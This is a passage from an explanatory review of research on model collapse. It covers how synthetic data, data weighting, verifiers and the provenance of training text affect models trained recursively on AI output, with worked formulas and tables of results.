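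The team also asked whether larger models resist synthetic data better. Their theory represents a neural network as a fixed random mixing of the inputs into m features, where m stands for the model's size. If the gap between synthetic and human data is considerable, larger models are harmed more, up to the point where m equals the number of examples and the model can fit them all exactly. Beyond that point, larger models may be harmed less, though some harm remains. In a small test with 450 human and 50 synthetic examples, the largest models did best when c² was 0 or 0.1, but medium-sized ones did best when it was 0.5 or 1.

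The GPT-2 results partly support this. The team trained models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters only on synthetic stories. The larger models had lower loss than the smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens but higher loss above about 30 billion. But the largest model was less than twice the size of the smallest, so the test is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

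### When the rare cases are missing

In the regression formula, synthetic data cover the same inputs as human data and differ only in their labels. Generators also leave out some items, and *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much harm this does. It ranks items, which may be words, facts or skills, by how common they are, and gives the item at rank i a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The learner memorises the correct answer for every item in its training data and fails on all others.

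With T human examples, the error falls in proportion to T^(−(1−1/β)). For β = 3/2, eight times as much data halves the error. If a generator produces only the k most common items, the error is instead of the order of

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term does not depend on T. For β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4% of the human distribution, so the error cannot fall below that. Adding synthetic data stops helping after roughly k^β examples, which is about 32,000 here.

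T₀ human examples contain only about T₀^(1/β) different items, so the output of a generator trained on them has a cut-off even if the sampling settings exclude nothing. A synthetic dataset much larger than the human dataset behind it therefore adds little.

A small amount of human data can end this plateau. If a fraction π of the dataset is human, the error starts to fall again after about k^β/π examples, and then falls as if the dataset held only its human examples. With 2% human data, the plateau in the example would last until about 1.6 million examples. The team tested that percentage on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, then used the fine-tuned model to write the ending of each passage for training the next model. Extra data became less useful with each generation. Adding a random 2% of the original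 passages at every stage greatly reduced the loss of performance.

This seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, where the penalty never disappears, even when 99.9% of the dataset is human. The results differ because the synthetic data is flawed in different ways. In the model of missing tails, synthetic data is correct but incomplete, so human examples only have to supply what is missing. In the regression model, synthetic labels contradict human ones for the same inputs, and the learner averages the two. *A Tale of Tails* acknowledges that its recovery result does not fully hold for ordinary text, where each context has many possible continuations and the generator gets their probabilities slightly wrong. The curve then bends down again but does not fully return to its old course. A curator would therefore want to know whether a source leaves material out or gets it wrong, and c² alone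 does not distinguish the two.

Developers might also buy the missing material. Dohmatob and colleagues show that this works fully only if the purchase starts almost exactly where the generator's coverage ends. They call a purchase that starts deeper in the tail "worthless", which is too strong for a finite dataset. In the example, buying everything beyond rank 2,000 would still reduce the lowest possible error from 2.4% to about 0.7%. Buying from rank 1,032 would reduce it to about 0.04%, but to find that rank, a buyer has to know which generator produced the data and what it had learned.

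### The gap changes from one generation to the next

The formula for mixtures treats c² as fixed. In practice the gap depends on how many human examples the generator learned from and on how many models stand between them and the new dataset. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, studied the replace loop in linear regression and found a second source of harm besides the steady growth in error. After g generations, the error is

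E = E_clean + ΔBias + g × S,

where E_clean is the error with human labels, ΔBias is an added bias and S is a term that depends on the noise and on the size of the datasets. The added bias disappears if every generator learns from at least as many examples as there are inputs. If generators have fewer, they cannot work out the whole rule, and the bias appears even when the labels contain no noise. It stays constant if all generators use the same inputs, and grows if each draws new ones.

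The linear growth changes the last row of the worked example. If each generator in a chain learns from 100,000 examples, the gap rises by about 0.01 per generation. When half the data is synthetic and comes from the first generation, keeping that half gives an error of 0.0125, compared with 0.02 for discarding it. The two errors are equal by the fourth generation, and after that discarding is better. The curator's decision therefore depends on which generation the synthetic data came from, which can't be determined by counting synthetic items.

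More synthetic data can even do harm. Statisticians often penalize large weights and relax the penalty as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues found that a schedule that is optimal for human data can make test error rise as a synthetic dataset grows. They derive a corrected schedule that avoids this, but the amount of human data used to train the generator still limits the learner.

The gap can also shrink. *Strong Model Collapse* analyses a scheme in which developers repeatedly replace the synthetic labels with the newest model's predictions. The next gap is then that model's error, so the part of the penalty that comes from the original gap is multiplied by p₂² in each round, or by a quarter if half the data are synthetic. After five rounds in the paper's test, the error again fell steadily with more data, but it was still higher than with the human half alone. The scheme also requires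 records of which data are synthetic and a supply of human data that grows at least as fast as the synthetic data.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, presented at ICML 2026, proves that a student trained only on a weaker teacher's imperfect labels can outperform the teacher, and by enough to improve the rate at which error falls with more data. The teacher's error therefore does not reliably predict how much harm its labels will do. The models are closely related to the random-feature networks in *Strong Model Collapse*, so the plateau is not a general law even for simple networks.

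The amount of synthetic data can matter even if the generator has no systematic error. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple language model that learns by counting tokens, so its only errors come from chance, as in the resampling example. If every generation trains on the same human examples plus new output from its predecessor, a large synthetic part gives these errors more weight. They derive an upper limit on the amount of synthetic data and conclude that there should be considerably less of it than human data. Chance errors are a kind of gap too, but a curator could reduce them only by using less of the generator's output or giving it more data to learn from, not by choosing a generator with a better rule.

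### Weighting synthetic data instead of discarding it

If data is labeled by origin, a developer can give synthetic items less weight in training instead of discarding them or mixing everything together. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, apply this weighting to any data from a more accessible source, whether collected under different circumstances or generated by a model. They find that such data can reduce test error if weighted correctly, and they propose a scaling law for predicting the best weight.

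A standard statistical rule for combining two independent estimates gives more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. In the last row of the worked example's table, where the amounts of human and synthetic data are equal and the gap is 0.01, the synthetic data get 40% of the weight. The error is 0.012, which is slightly lower than with plain mixing and much lower than if the synthetic data are discarded. In the first row, where the gap is 1, the synthetic data get 1% of the weight, and the error is almost the same as without them.

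Dohmatob and colleagues reply that weighting does not solve the problem. Any fixed weight on data with a fixed gap leaves a plateau, and as the human dataset grows, the best weight on synthetic data goes to zero. In their test with 10,000 human examples and 100 inputs, the best weight was already close to zero. This is a fair objection to using synthetic data as a permanent substitute for human data, but developers still need labels of origin to lower the weight on synthetic data at all.

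He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, look at a loop in which developers collect n new human examples in each generation and add m synthetic ones from the previous model. They no longer have the earlier human data, perhaps because privacy law limited how long they could keep it. For several classes of statistical model, the best constant weight on the human batch is approximately

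w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where k = n/m.

With equal amounts it is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error, as a multiple of the error from one human batch alone, is also w*. Plain mixing weights every item equally and always does worse:

| Synthetic items per human item | Error with the best weight | Error with plain mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
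| 99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The table follows from He and colleagues' formula for estimating the mean of a bell curve. Ignoring the data's origin adds little error when the amounts of human and synthetic data are equal, but it makes the error about five times as large when synthetic data dominate. The researchers conclude that keeping the two kinds of data distinguishable is crucial for accuracy, and they suggest using watermarks and detection methods to do so.

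More synthetic data always helps in this setting, contrary to what the formula for mixtures suggests, because the generator belongs to the right family of models and receives new human data in every round. Its output has no permanent gap from human data and carries information from human batches that the developers no longer have. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the analysis to models with more parameters than training examples, with a new human label alongside each synthetic one. In that case, the best weight on the human labels is never below one half.

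Weighting is still a poor substitute for keeping the original human data. With a constant weight, the error in He's loop levels off because each generation retains only part of what earlier human batches contained. If developers could keep every human batch, the error would continue to fall in inverse proportion to the number of batches. Two human batches give an error of 0.5. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best constant weight gets the error no lower than 0.62, however many generations the loop runs.

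## Does it matter which people, or which models, the data come from?

The formulas for mixtures treat human data as one distribution and synthetic data as another. But human text comes from many sources, and a senator's tweet has little in common with the opening of an encyclopaedia article. If only the synthetic share mattered, a training loop that began with tweets would degrade about as much as one that began with Wikipedia. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*.

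The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 8,000 human texts from a single dataset and had it write new ones. In each later generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model, one of four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 4,000 texts drawn at random from everything collected so far. They then added 4,000 texts to the pool, some written by that model and the rest by people. The loop ran for 20 generations. This is the "subsample" regime with a steady supply of new human text, so it is much milder than the loop in the *Nature* paper.

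The five datasets were tweets by the general public, tweets by US senators, two collections of Reddit posts, and opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. A larger language model graded output quality from 0 to 100. The team measured semantic diversity by how much 250 generated texts differed in meaning.

The synthetic share did matter. For the public tweets, output barely changed when one new text in sixteen was synthetic. Losses of quality and diversity grew at one in eight and one in four, then levelled off at about one half. But at the same share, some datasets lost more than others. One Reddit collection lost both quality and diversity, while the other, drawn from 50 high-quality forums, lost little of either, so a website's name alone doesn't describe a source precisely enough.

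For the Wikipedia data, the largest drops oddly came at intermediate shares of synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it resembles what they would have written. If so, a model trained on a half-and-half mixture would largely ignore the human half and learn from fewer examples. A toy simulation with this bias produced the same pattern, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

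### What makes a source robust?

To find out which properties of human text affect the losses, the team took 200 clusters of texts from each of four datasets. They ran the loop on each of the 800 clusters at two synthetic shares, one eighth and one quarter, for a total of 1,600 chains. They then used regression to relate six properties of the human text to the losses. The table gives the results for all the chains together.

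| Property of the human text | Loss of quality | Loss of semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More varied meaning (semantic diversity) | Smaller | No clear effect |
| More positive tone | Smaller | No clear effect |
| More varied wording (lexical diversity) | Larger | Larger |
| Closer to a single bell-shaped cloud when mapped by meaning | Larger | Larger |
| Longer texts | Larger | No clear effect |

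In regressions on single datasets, semantic diversity was also associated with smaller losses of diversity. Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor of harm. The researchers suggest that keeping lexical diversity low, unless semantic diversity accompanies it, might limit the damage. This advice is risky for curators because dialect, slang and rare words all increase lexical diversity, and collapse removes rare items first.

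Regressions can't show that these properties cause the differences, but the team also tested quality more directly by sorting the texts into four grades. The best public tweets had major quality losses only when a quarter of the new texts were synthetic, while lower grades had them at one eighth. The Reddit collections showed no strong difference between grades, so quality protects some sources but not others.

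Developers usually train on many sources, and a good source might reduce the harm from a bad one. To test this, Kovač and colleagues combined tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs in 200 mixed datasets and had the models write all three kinds of text. They checked whether the six properties of each kind of human text predicted losses in each kind of output. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects linked one kind of human text to losses in a different kind of output.

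Even those three effects may be due to chance, since the analysis allowed for 72 possible effects between domains, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance alone. By contrast, 18 of the 36 possible effects within a domain were significant. With 200 chains, the analysis could have missed a weak influence, but it found no sign that good Wikipedia articles protect a model's Reddit posts. The share of machine-written text also differs between parts of the web, so an average for the whole web would be a poor guide to any one part.

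The source of the data can even determine the direction of a change. The team mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by senators in five proportions and tracked the political lean of the output. Neutral tweets replaced extreme ones on both sides. A strong lean in the human tweets shrank, whichever side it favoured. A moderate lean to the left grew, and a moderate lean to the right became a lean to the left. Depending on the mixture, a researcher who tested only one could have concluded that such loops reduce, amplify or reverse bias.

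All these results come from small models, light fine-tuning and English text. They also depend on the model that did the grading. On a set of stories that people had rated, its quality scores correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.52, roughly the same as an established automatic judge. The same model rated political lean, so any lean of its own would shift the point at which a bias seems to grow or reverse.

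### Open-ended writing and junk tweets

The kind of writing matters too. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model for six rounds on news summaries, scientific abstracts or short stories. From the second round on, each model was trained only on the previous model's output. The table shows how much of the human texts' diversity remained in the sixth model's output, calculated from the team's figures.

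| Measure of diversity | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 50% | 55% | 27% |
| Different three-word sequences | 61% | 39% | 55% |
| Sentence structure | 26% | 91% | 40% |
| Meaning | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in story writing, the most open-ended task. Vocabulary did shrink fastest in stories, but abstracts lost more of their three-word sequences and summaries lost more variety in sentence structure. The team also used more random sampling for stories than for the other tasks, so the tasks differed in more than the kind of writing. It is safer to conclude that each kind of text loses something different, and that variety of meaning lasts longest. Adding fresh human stories in every round, about one for every four synthetic ones, slowed the decline only slightly.

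Human text alone can also do harm. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four language models on tweets from 2021 to 2023. They compared "junk" tweets with control tweets in datasets of about 1.2 million tokens each, and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk tweets were short and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while control tweets were long and had none. Under the second, a language model sorted the tweets by content and classed clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as junk.

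The researchers then tested one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on school science questions that it had to reason through step by step:

| Share of junk | Correct answers, junk defined by popularity and length | Correct answers, junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Short, popular tweets did more damage than tweets with poor content. The effect of poor content disappeared once a fifth of the data came from the control group. When the team separated popularity from length, popularity lowered the score by 16.6 points and brevity by 10. Length mattered more than popularity for finding information in long documents.

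The popularity result matters for provenance because the number of likes is not part of a tweet's text and, in this dataset, was only loosely related to the quality of the content. A curator who keeps only the text can no longer filter by likes.

The study is a pilot on one platform, and part of the harm came from training on tweets of any kind. The model answered 77.2% of the questions correctly before the extra training, more than it did after training on the popularity test's control tweets. Further fine-tuning on almost five times as many tokens as the junk contained still left the model 17.3 points below its original level. No model learned from another's output, so this is not model collapse. But *Strong Model Collapse* counts any data that differ from the test data as synthetic, and by that definition human tweets can also have a large quality gap.

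### Learning from itself, from a better model or from several

Synthetic data also differ by source. In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to translate German into English, using 5,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The English versions came from human translators, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 itself or Llama 2. The team then tested each fine-tuned model on 10,000 other sentences.

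| Source of the English translations | Their BLEU score | Effect on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reference | Clear improvement |
| GPT-4 | 0.345 | Slight improvement |
| GPT-3.5 itself | 0.343 | No significant change |
| Llama 2 | 0.242 | Clear decline |

The synthetic share was 100% in the last three cases, so it can't explain the differences between them. The order matches the quality of the translations. GPT-3.5 still did not improve when the team gave it twenty times as many of its own translations, so more data did not make up for a poor source.

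The comparison probably makes the human translations look better than they are. BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording matches a reference translation, and here the references came from the same proceedings as the human training data. Fine-tuning on those data also teaches a model the house style of the parliament's translators, which raises its score even if its translations are no more accurate.

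The team also trained small translation models from scratch, a weak one on 50,000 sentence pairs and a strong one on 500,000. At first, the weak model learned more from the strong model's translations than from human ones, but after about 300,000 examples, human data were better. The formula for mixtures similarly predicts that synthetic data with a small gap help a model while data are scarce and then make its performance plateau. The strong model had learned from ten times as many human sentences as the weak one, so its translations could pass on some of what that human data contained.

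Combining the output of several models helped only if the models were about equally good. A blend of translations by GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave results between those of the two alone. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's translations were almost equal in quality, and a blend of them worked better than either. This blend worked as well as the same amount of human data, and twice as much of it worked better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to more varied wording, since the human translations of the 5,000 sentences contained 14,604 different words and GPT-4's only 13,731.

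They nevertheless conclude that synthetic data cannot easily replace human data. Their fine-tuning results support this, but the blend shows that it does not hold for every combination of models and every amount of data. Both models in the blend had been trained on human text.

### A web filled by several models

Wang noted in *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) that most research on collapse has dealt with one model at a time. A web crawler, however, collects the output of many models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) simulated this with two copies of a small Llama model in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* They trained both on the same collection of books, one also on science questions and the other also on school mathematics problems. In each of 15 rounds, the two models added their output to a common pool, and the researchers retrained both on a mixture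 of the pool and their original human data.

The table shows test loss at the start and at the end.

| Synthetic share | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| 100% | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

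When half the training data were synthetic, each model improved at the other's subject and lost almost nothing at its own. The maths model never trained on the human-written science questions, but it trained on text from a model that had. In this experiment, using half synthetic data worked better overall than using none, because the synthetic text carried information from human data that the model receiving it lacked. With only synthetic data, both models became worse at their own subjects.

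The exchange also made the models more alike. On science prompts, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, but fell slightly when they did not train on each other's output. As models become more alike, they gain less from training on each other's output, so the gains may not last. The experiments covered only two or three models of up to 3 billion parameters, and all the new data in the pool were synthetic. Models that share a base can also pass on traits that readers cannot see in the text.

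*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tests whether training several models instead of one reduces collapse. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, and in each round they pooled all the output and divided it again. A single model did best only for the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity, and over twenty rounds the best number of models was higher still. Groups also kept their advantage when the researchers replaced 10% of the synthetic text with human text in each round.

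The reason is less certain. When 16 models split the data, each trains on only a sixteenth of it per round and so may change less, which could by itself slow the decline. In a pilot experiment, Kovač and colleagues varied the number of models per generation from 1 to 20, and the effect of the proportion of synthetic data stayed much the same. Using more models may delay the damage, but neither experiment suggests that it can replace human data.

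### Where human data must enter

Wu and colleagues proved that a model avoids collapse in the long run only if everything that feeds it traces back to a stable source, such as people or a model that never retrains. In one of their examples, model A learned from human data once and never retrains. Model B learns only from A. Models C, D and E learn from A, B and some of one another, and C also receives human data. None of them collapses, because A is stable and everything else traces back to it or to people. Adding a single link to this example can break the condition.

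Then A's developers start retraining it on B's output. A and B now learn only from each other, and their errors grow without limit. C, D and E learn from both, so all five models collapse, including C, which has its own supply of human data.

More human data for C would not help, because A and B do not learn from C. By the theorem, A or B must train on human data, and even a small share is enough as long as it does not shrink towards zero. Every group of models that would otherwise learn only from one another therefore needs human data. C's developers can't tell from their own dataset whether each group has received it. They would need to know what the models that generated their synthetic data had trained on.

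The theory assumes that all the models are trying to learn the same unchanging truth, which is why a frozen model can serve as a stable source. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, drops this assumption. In Le's model, fresh human data supply a given fact with probability φ in each generation. If they don't, the next model can copy it from the last one, and copying succeeds with probability σ. The fact itself changes with probability u. In the long run, the share of facts that the model has right is

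φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

Suppose copying is perfect (σ = 1) and fresh data supply a tenth of the facts in each generation. If the facts never change, the model eventually gets them all right. If 5% of them change per generation, its accuracy settles at about 69%, and the rest of its answers are out of date. Raising the fresh supply to three tenths increases accuracy to about 90%. An archive of old human text can't supply the updated facts, however large it is, so a curator has to know when a text was written as well as who wrote it.

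Le tested both kinds of loss on small language models. In the fixed setting, Le fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125M on Wikipedia text in each of ten generations. With only synthetic data, the last generation's training text contained 59% as many of the rarer words as at the start. With 10%, 30% and 50% fresh human text, the figures were 69%, 81% and 89%. In the changing setting, models learned 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the more outdated answers the models gave. Models that started from their predecessor's parameters retained more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when they changed.

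The fresh data have to come from people, who can now ask a model instead of finding things out themselves. Le analyses this choice using Rogers' paradox, a theory from the study of cultural evolution. Asking takes less effort, so people turn to the model until its errors offset, on average, the effort it saves. They are then no better off than if the model did not exist, and some of them must still find things out to supply the model with new information. People can escape this if they check the model's answers and look for themselves when an answer fails, because the checking brings in new information.

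## Can checking the content replace knowing the origin?

Developers can also bring new information into the loop by checking the training data, and some researchers think this makes the data's origin largely irrelevant. In their view, a correct proof is worth learning from whether a student or a model wrote it, and a false claim does harm whoever made it, so curators should judge each item by its content. If the checks are good enough, curators don't need provenance records. For web text, Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that the AI researcher Pablo Villalobos expects the filters that already remove spam and low-quality pages to remove low-quality AI text as well.

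### How a check adds information

A verifier is a person, program or model that decides which synthetic items are good enough to keep. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a verifier can improve a model even if every item it keeps is synthetic. They used a linear algebra task, training a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. They trained it on 200,000 examples and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

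The model's single answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When the team had it propose 50 answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4%. But the answer the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%. The model often produced a correct answer that it did not rate most probable, so a verifier that picks out correct answers adds information the model lacks.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how much outside information such a loop needs. Each round of their procedure has three steps:

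1. The current model writes several answers to every prompt, and the verifier keeps a correct one if there is one.
2. An outside source, such as human annotators, answers the remaining prompts. Only a fraction β of these answers has to be correct.
3. The developers add the verified answers to the training data, along with all the outside answers at a low weight, and train the next model.

They proved that the model's accuracy approaches 100% for any β above zero. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, the outside source is right 10% of the time, and its answers get a total weight of 0.01 per round. By the theorem, 74 rounds with 179 answers per prompt are enough to reach 99% accuracy with a probability above 98%.

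This strongly supports the view that origin doesn't matter, but the assumptions are generous. The verifier never makes a mistake, the model reproduces its training data exactly, and accuracy is measured on the same prompts the model trained on. The goal also ignores variety, so a model could meet it by answering every request for a story with the same good story, even though it would have collapsed by several of the usual definitions. Some correct answers still have to come from outside, because the guarantee fails if β is zero.

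### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

Real verifiers make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worked out how many a loop can tolerate. In their theory, each question has two possible answers, and the generator gives the wrong one with probability p. The verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct answers then make up the majority of what it keeps if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

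p < p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on the selected answers is always right if p is below p* and always wrong if p is above it.

| Correct answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | Highest tolerable error rate of the generator (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no verification) | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 30% | 3% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters, so a strict verifier can discard most of the correct answers and still be better than a lenient one. This holds only while synthetic data are plentiful. The ratio also doesn't reflect which correct answers the verifier discards, which is important.

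With limited data, the change from success to failure is gradual. In one of the team's simulations with a weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 selected items did better than models trained on more, because the extra data reinforced the verifier's mistakes.

The eigenvalue task followed the theory fairly closely. Without verification, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from a fiftieth as many. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Other verifiers kept every correct solution and a random part of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, so the verifier could let through about 54% of the wrong solutions.

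The team's other experiment used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of selecting summaries for training the next model:

- Selection by word overlap with the professional summary of the same article worked best. The top eighth of the synthetic summaries trained a better model than the full set of professional summaries did.
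- Selection by Llama 2 itself, which kept the summaries it found most probable, also produced a model better than the generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the additional articles, which the generator had not trained on.
- Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as random selection.

A stronger model is therefore not automatically a better verifier. The team attributes this to correlation between the verifier's errors and the generator's, and suggests measuring p* before training.

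The first result is impressive, but the verifier needed a human summary of every article as its standard, so it did not replace human data here. Even the self-selected summaries depended on articles that journalists had written.

### Where repeated checking leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of generating synthetic data, checking it with an imperfect verifier and retraining. They again used linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic example if its label is close enough to what θ_c predicts. Developers see only whether each example was accepted, not θ_c itself.

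In the first round, the check removes examples that chance errors have pushed far from the truth, so the next model varies less. The check also pulls the model towards the verifier's own mistakes. If those mistakes are small and there are enough synthetic examples, the new model is still better than one trained on the human data alone.

Over many rounds, the model moves toward the verifier's estimate, θ_c. Yi and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c by at most ρ², where ρ is below 1, plus some sampling noise that disappears if the synthetic datasets keep growing. With ρ = 0.9 and ignoring that noise, less than 2% of the original squared distance would be left after 20 rounds. A stricter verifier makes the model approach θ_c faster but does not change the endpoint.

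In this setting, repeated checking therefore helps in the long run only if the verifier is closer to the truth than the first model was. A slightly biased verifier can produce early gains that later stop or partly reverse, and developers could easily miss this if they evaluated only the first few rounds.

The team tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 of them and retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a verifier trained on all 60,000 images kept the 10% of synthetic digits that looked most real. The generator's Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, improved quickly and reached 21.17 at best, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Without verification, the digits degraded badly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

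The generator was trained on only 500 human images, but the other 59,500 still influenced it through the verifier. A curator who recorded only the generator's training data would miss most of the human data behind the result. Developers who rely on verification therefore need to know the origin of the verifier's training data, rather than that of each item. If they retrained the verifier on the output it had accepted, it would no longer add outside information.

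### Selection in public text

Editors, moderators and search engines also determine which text is visible on the web long before a curator sees it, and later models learn from the result. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates two forces that shape this text. Drift is the loss of rare forms through chance, as in the resampling example. Selection is any rule that affects what gets published, and its effect depends on the rule.

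Riis works with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. In the theory, these models may also look several words ahead before choosing a word. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, they publish the text they generate, so the public record only reflects its own statistics. In the long run, the record can settle only in a "shallow" state, where a model with a short window can reproduce all its patterns, so looking ahead no longer helps.

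Normative publication selects text for quality, correctness or novelty. If meeting the standard requires structure that a model with a short context window cannot produce, that structure stays in the public record. In real text, such structure might be an argument whose conclusion depends on a premise several pages earlier.

Riis compared descriptive and normative publication in an experiment with an alphabet of five symbols and the same starting conditions for both rules. Riis measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual five-symbol sequences and those that a model of three-symbol sequences would produce, where zero means the text is shallow. Over 40 generations, the divergence fell practically to zero under descriptive publication but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under normative publication. A heading for the same experiment gives 0.109 instead of 2.57, so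 the size of the effect is uncertain, but both values are above zero, as the theorem predicts.

Selection can also reduce variety. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with a filter that favoured continuations for which the model still had full context. The filter let the model continue for longer without falling back on a shorter window, but it made the text more repetitive. The theorems hold for n-grams, and Riis does not claim that language models follow the same equations.

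Content checks can be expected to work on programs and formal proofs, because tests and proof checkers give a clear pass or fail. Open-ended prose has no such test. Riis warns that selecting prose may only reinforce what editors and readers already like, and Yi and colleagues note that any single score for open-ended writing is subjective.

When curators can't check a text, its origin may be their best evidence of its quality. For example, they can't test the advice on a health forum by reading it, but knowing that a nurse wrote it gives them some reason to trust it. Much of what language models learn from is prose that curators can't check by reading.

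Even when every program or proof in a dataset is correct, the dataset can lack useful parts of the original human work. If people publish only the finished program, for example, the dataset won't include the failed attempts, from which a later model could have learned to find and fix errors.

### Verifiers with a narrow view

A verifier can also reject good items because they are unlike anything in its reference data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for institutions such as hospitals and banks, which often can't pool their data for privacy reasons. A hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients may discard realistic records of the kinds of people it rarely treats.

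Qiao and colleagues analyzed the bell curve theoretically in a loop that accumulates all the data, where the variance normally stays close to the original. They added a verifier that keeps only the samples closest to a local target. The mean then moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool. After t generations, the variance is at most of the order of t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive number that can grow as selection becomes stricter. With ψ = 1/2, for example, this bound halves each time the number of generations quadruples.

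So a check meant to prevent collapse can cause it in a loop that would otherwise have been stable. Keeping the original data doesn't help in this case, because every new batch is narrower than the pool and the original batch makes up a shrinking share of the pool.

The team also tested image generators on photographs of objects and faces. They divided human photographs unevenly among ten parties, which served as the references for selection. In each of ten rounds, a selection method chose a quarter of the newly generated images for the pool. The table gives the final Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better).

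| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the local average | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the local spread | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Reference built jointly by all parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On the object photographs in CIFAR-10, two of the three usual methods did worse than picking images at random. When the verifier had only photographs of aeroplanes as its reference, the other nine categories declined rapidly. On faces, all the methods beat random selection, probably because faces look alike and even a biased reference captures their basic features. Selection also reduced the damage on CIFAR-10 when each party's photographs were representative of the whole.

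In the best method, the parties computed a joint summary of their data without exchanging photographs. The experiment was a hard test because it left the original training photographs out of the accumulated pool. Still, developers could not have found the problem from the verifier's accuracy on familiar images. They would have needed to know whose photographs the verifier used and which kinds were missing.

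### Learning from a mixture without labels

Better training methods might make both verifiers and labels of origin unnecessary. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied this for classification into two categories in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. In every round, the previous model labels a share α of the new examples, and the rest get correct labels. The learner keeps all the examples but doesn't know which labels are synthetic.

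The standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. With enough human-labelled data, the chosen rule performs arbitrarily close to the best available one. Amin and colleagues proved that the method can fail on mixed data if α is above one half.

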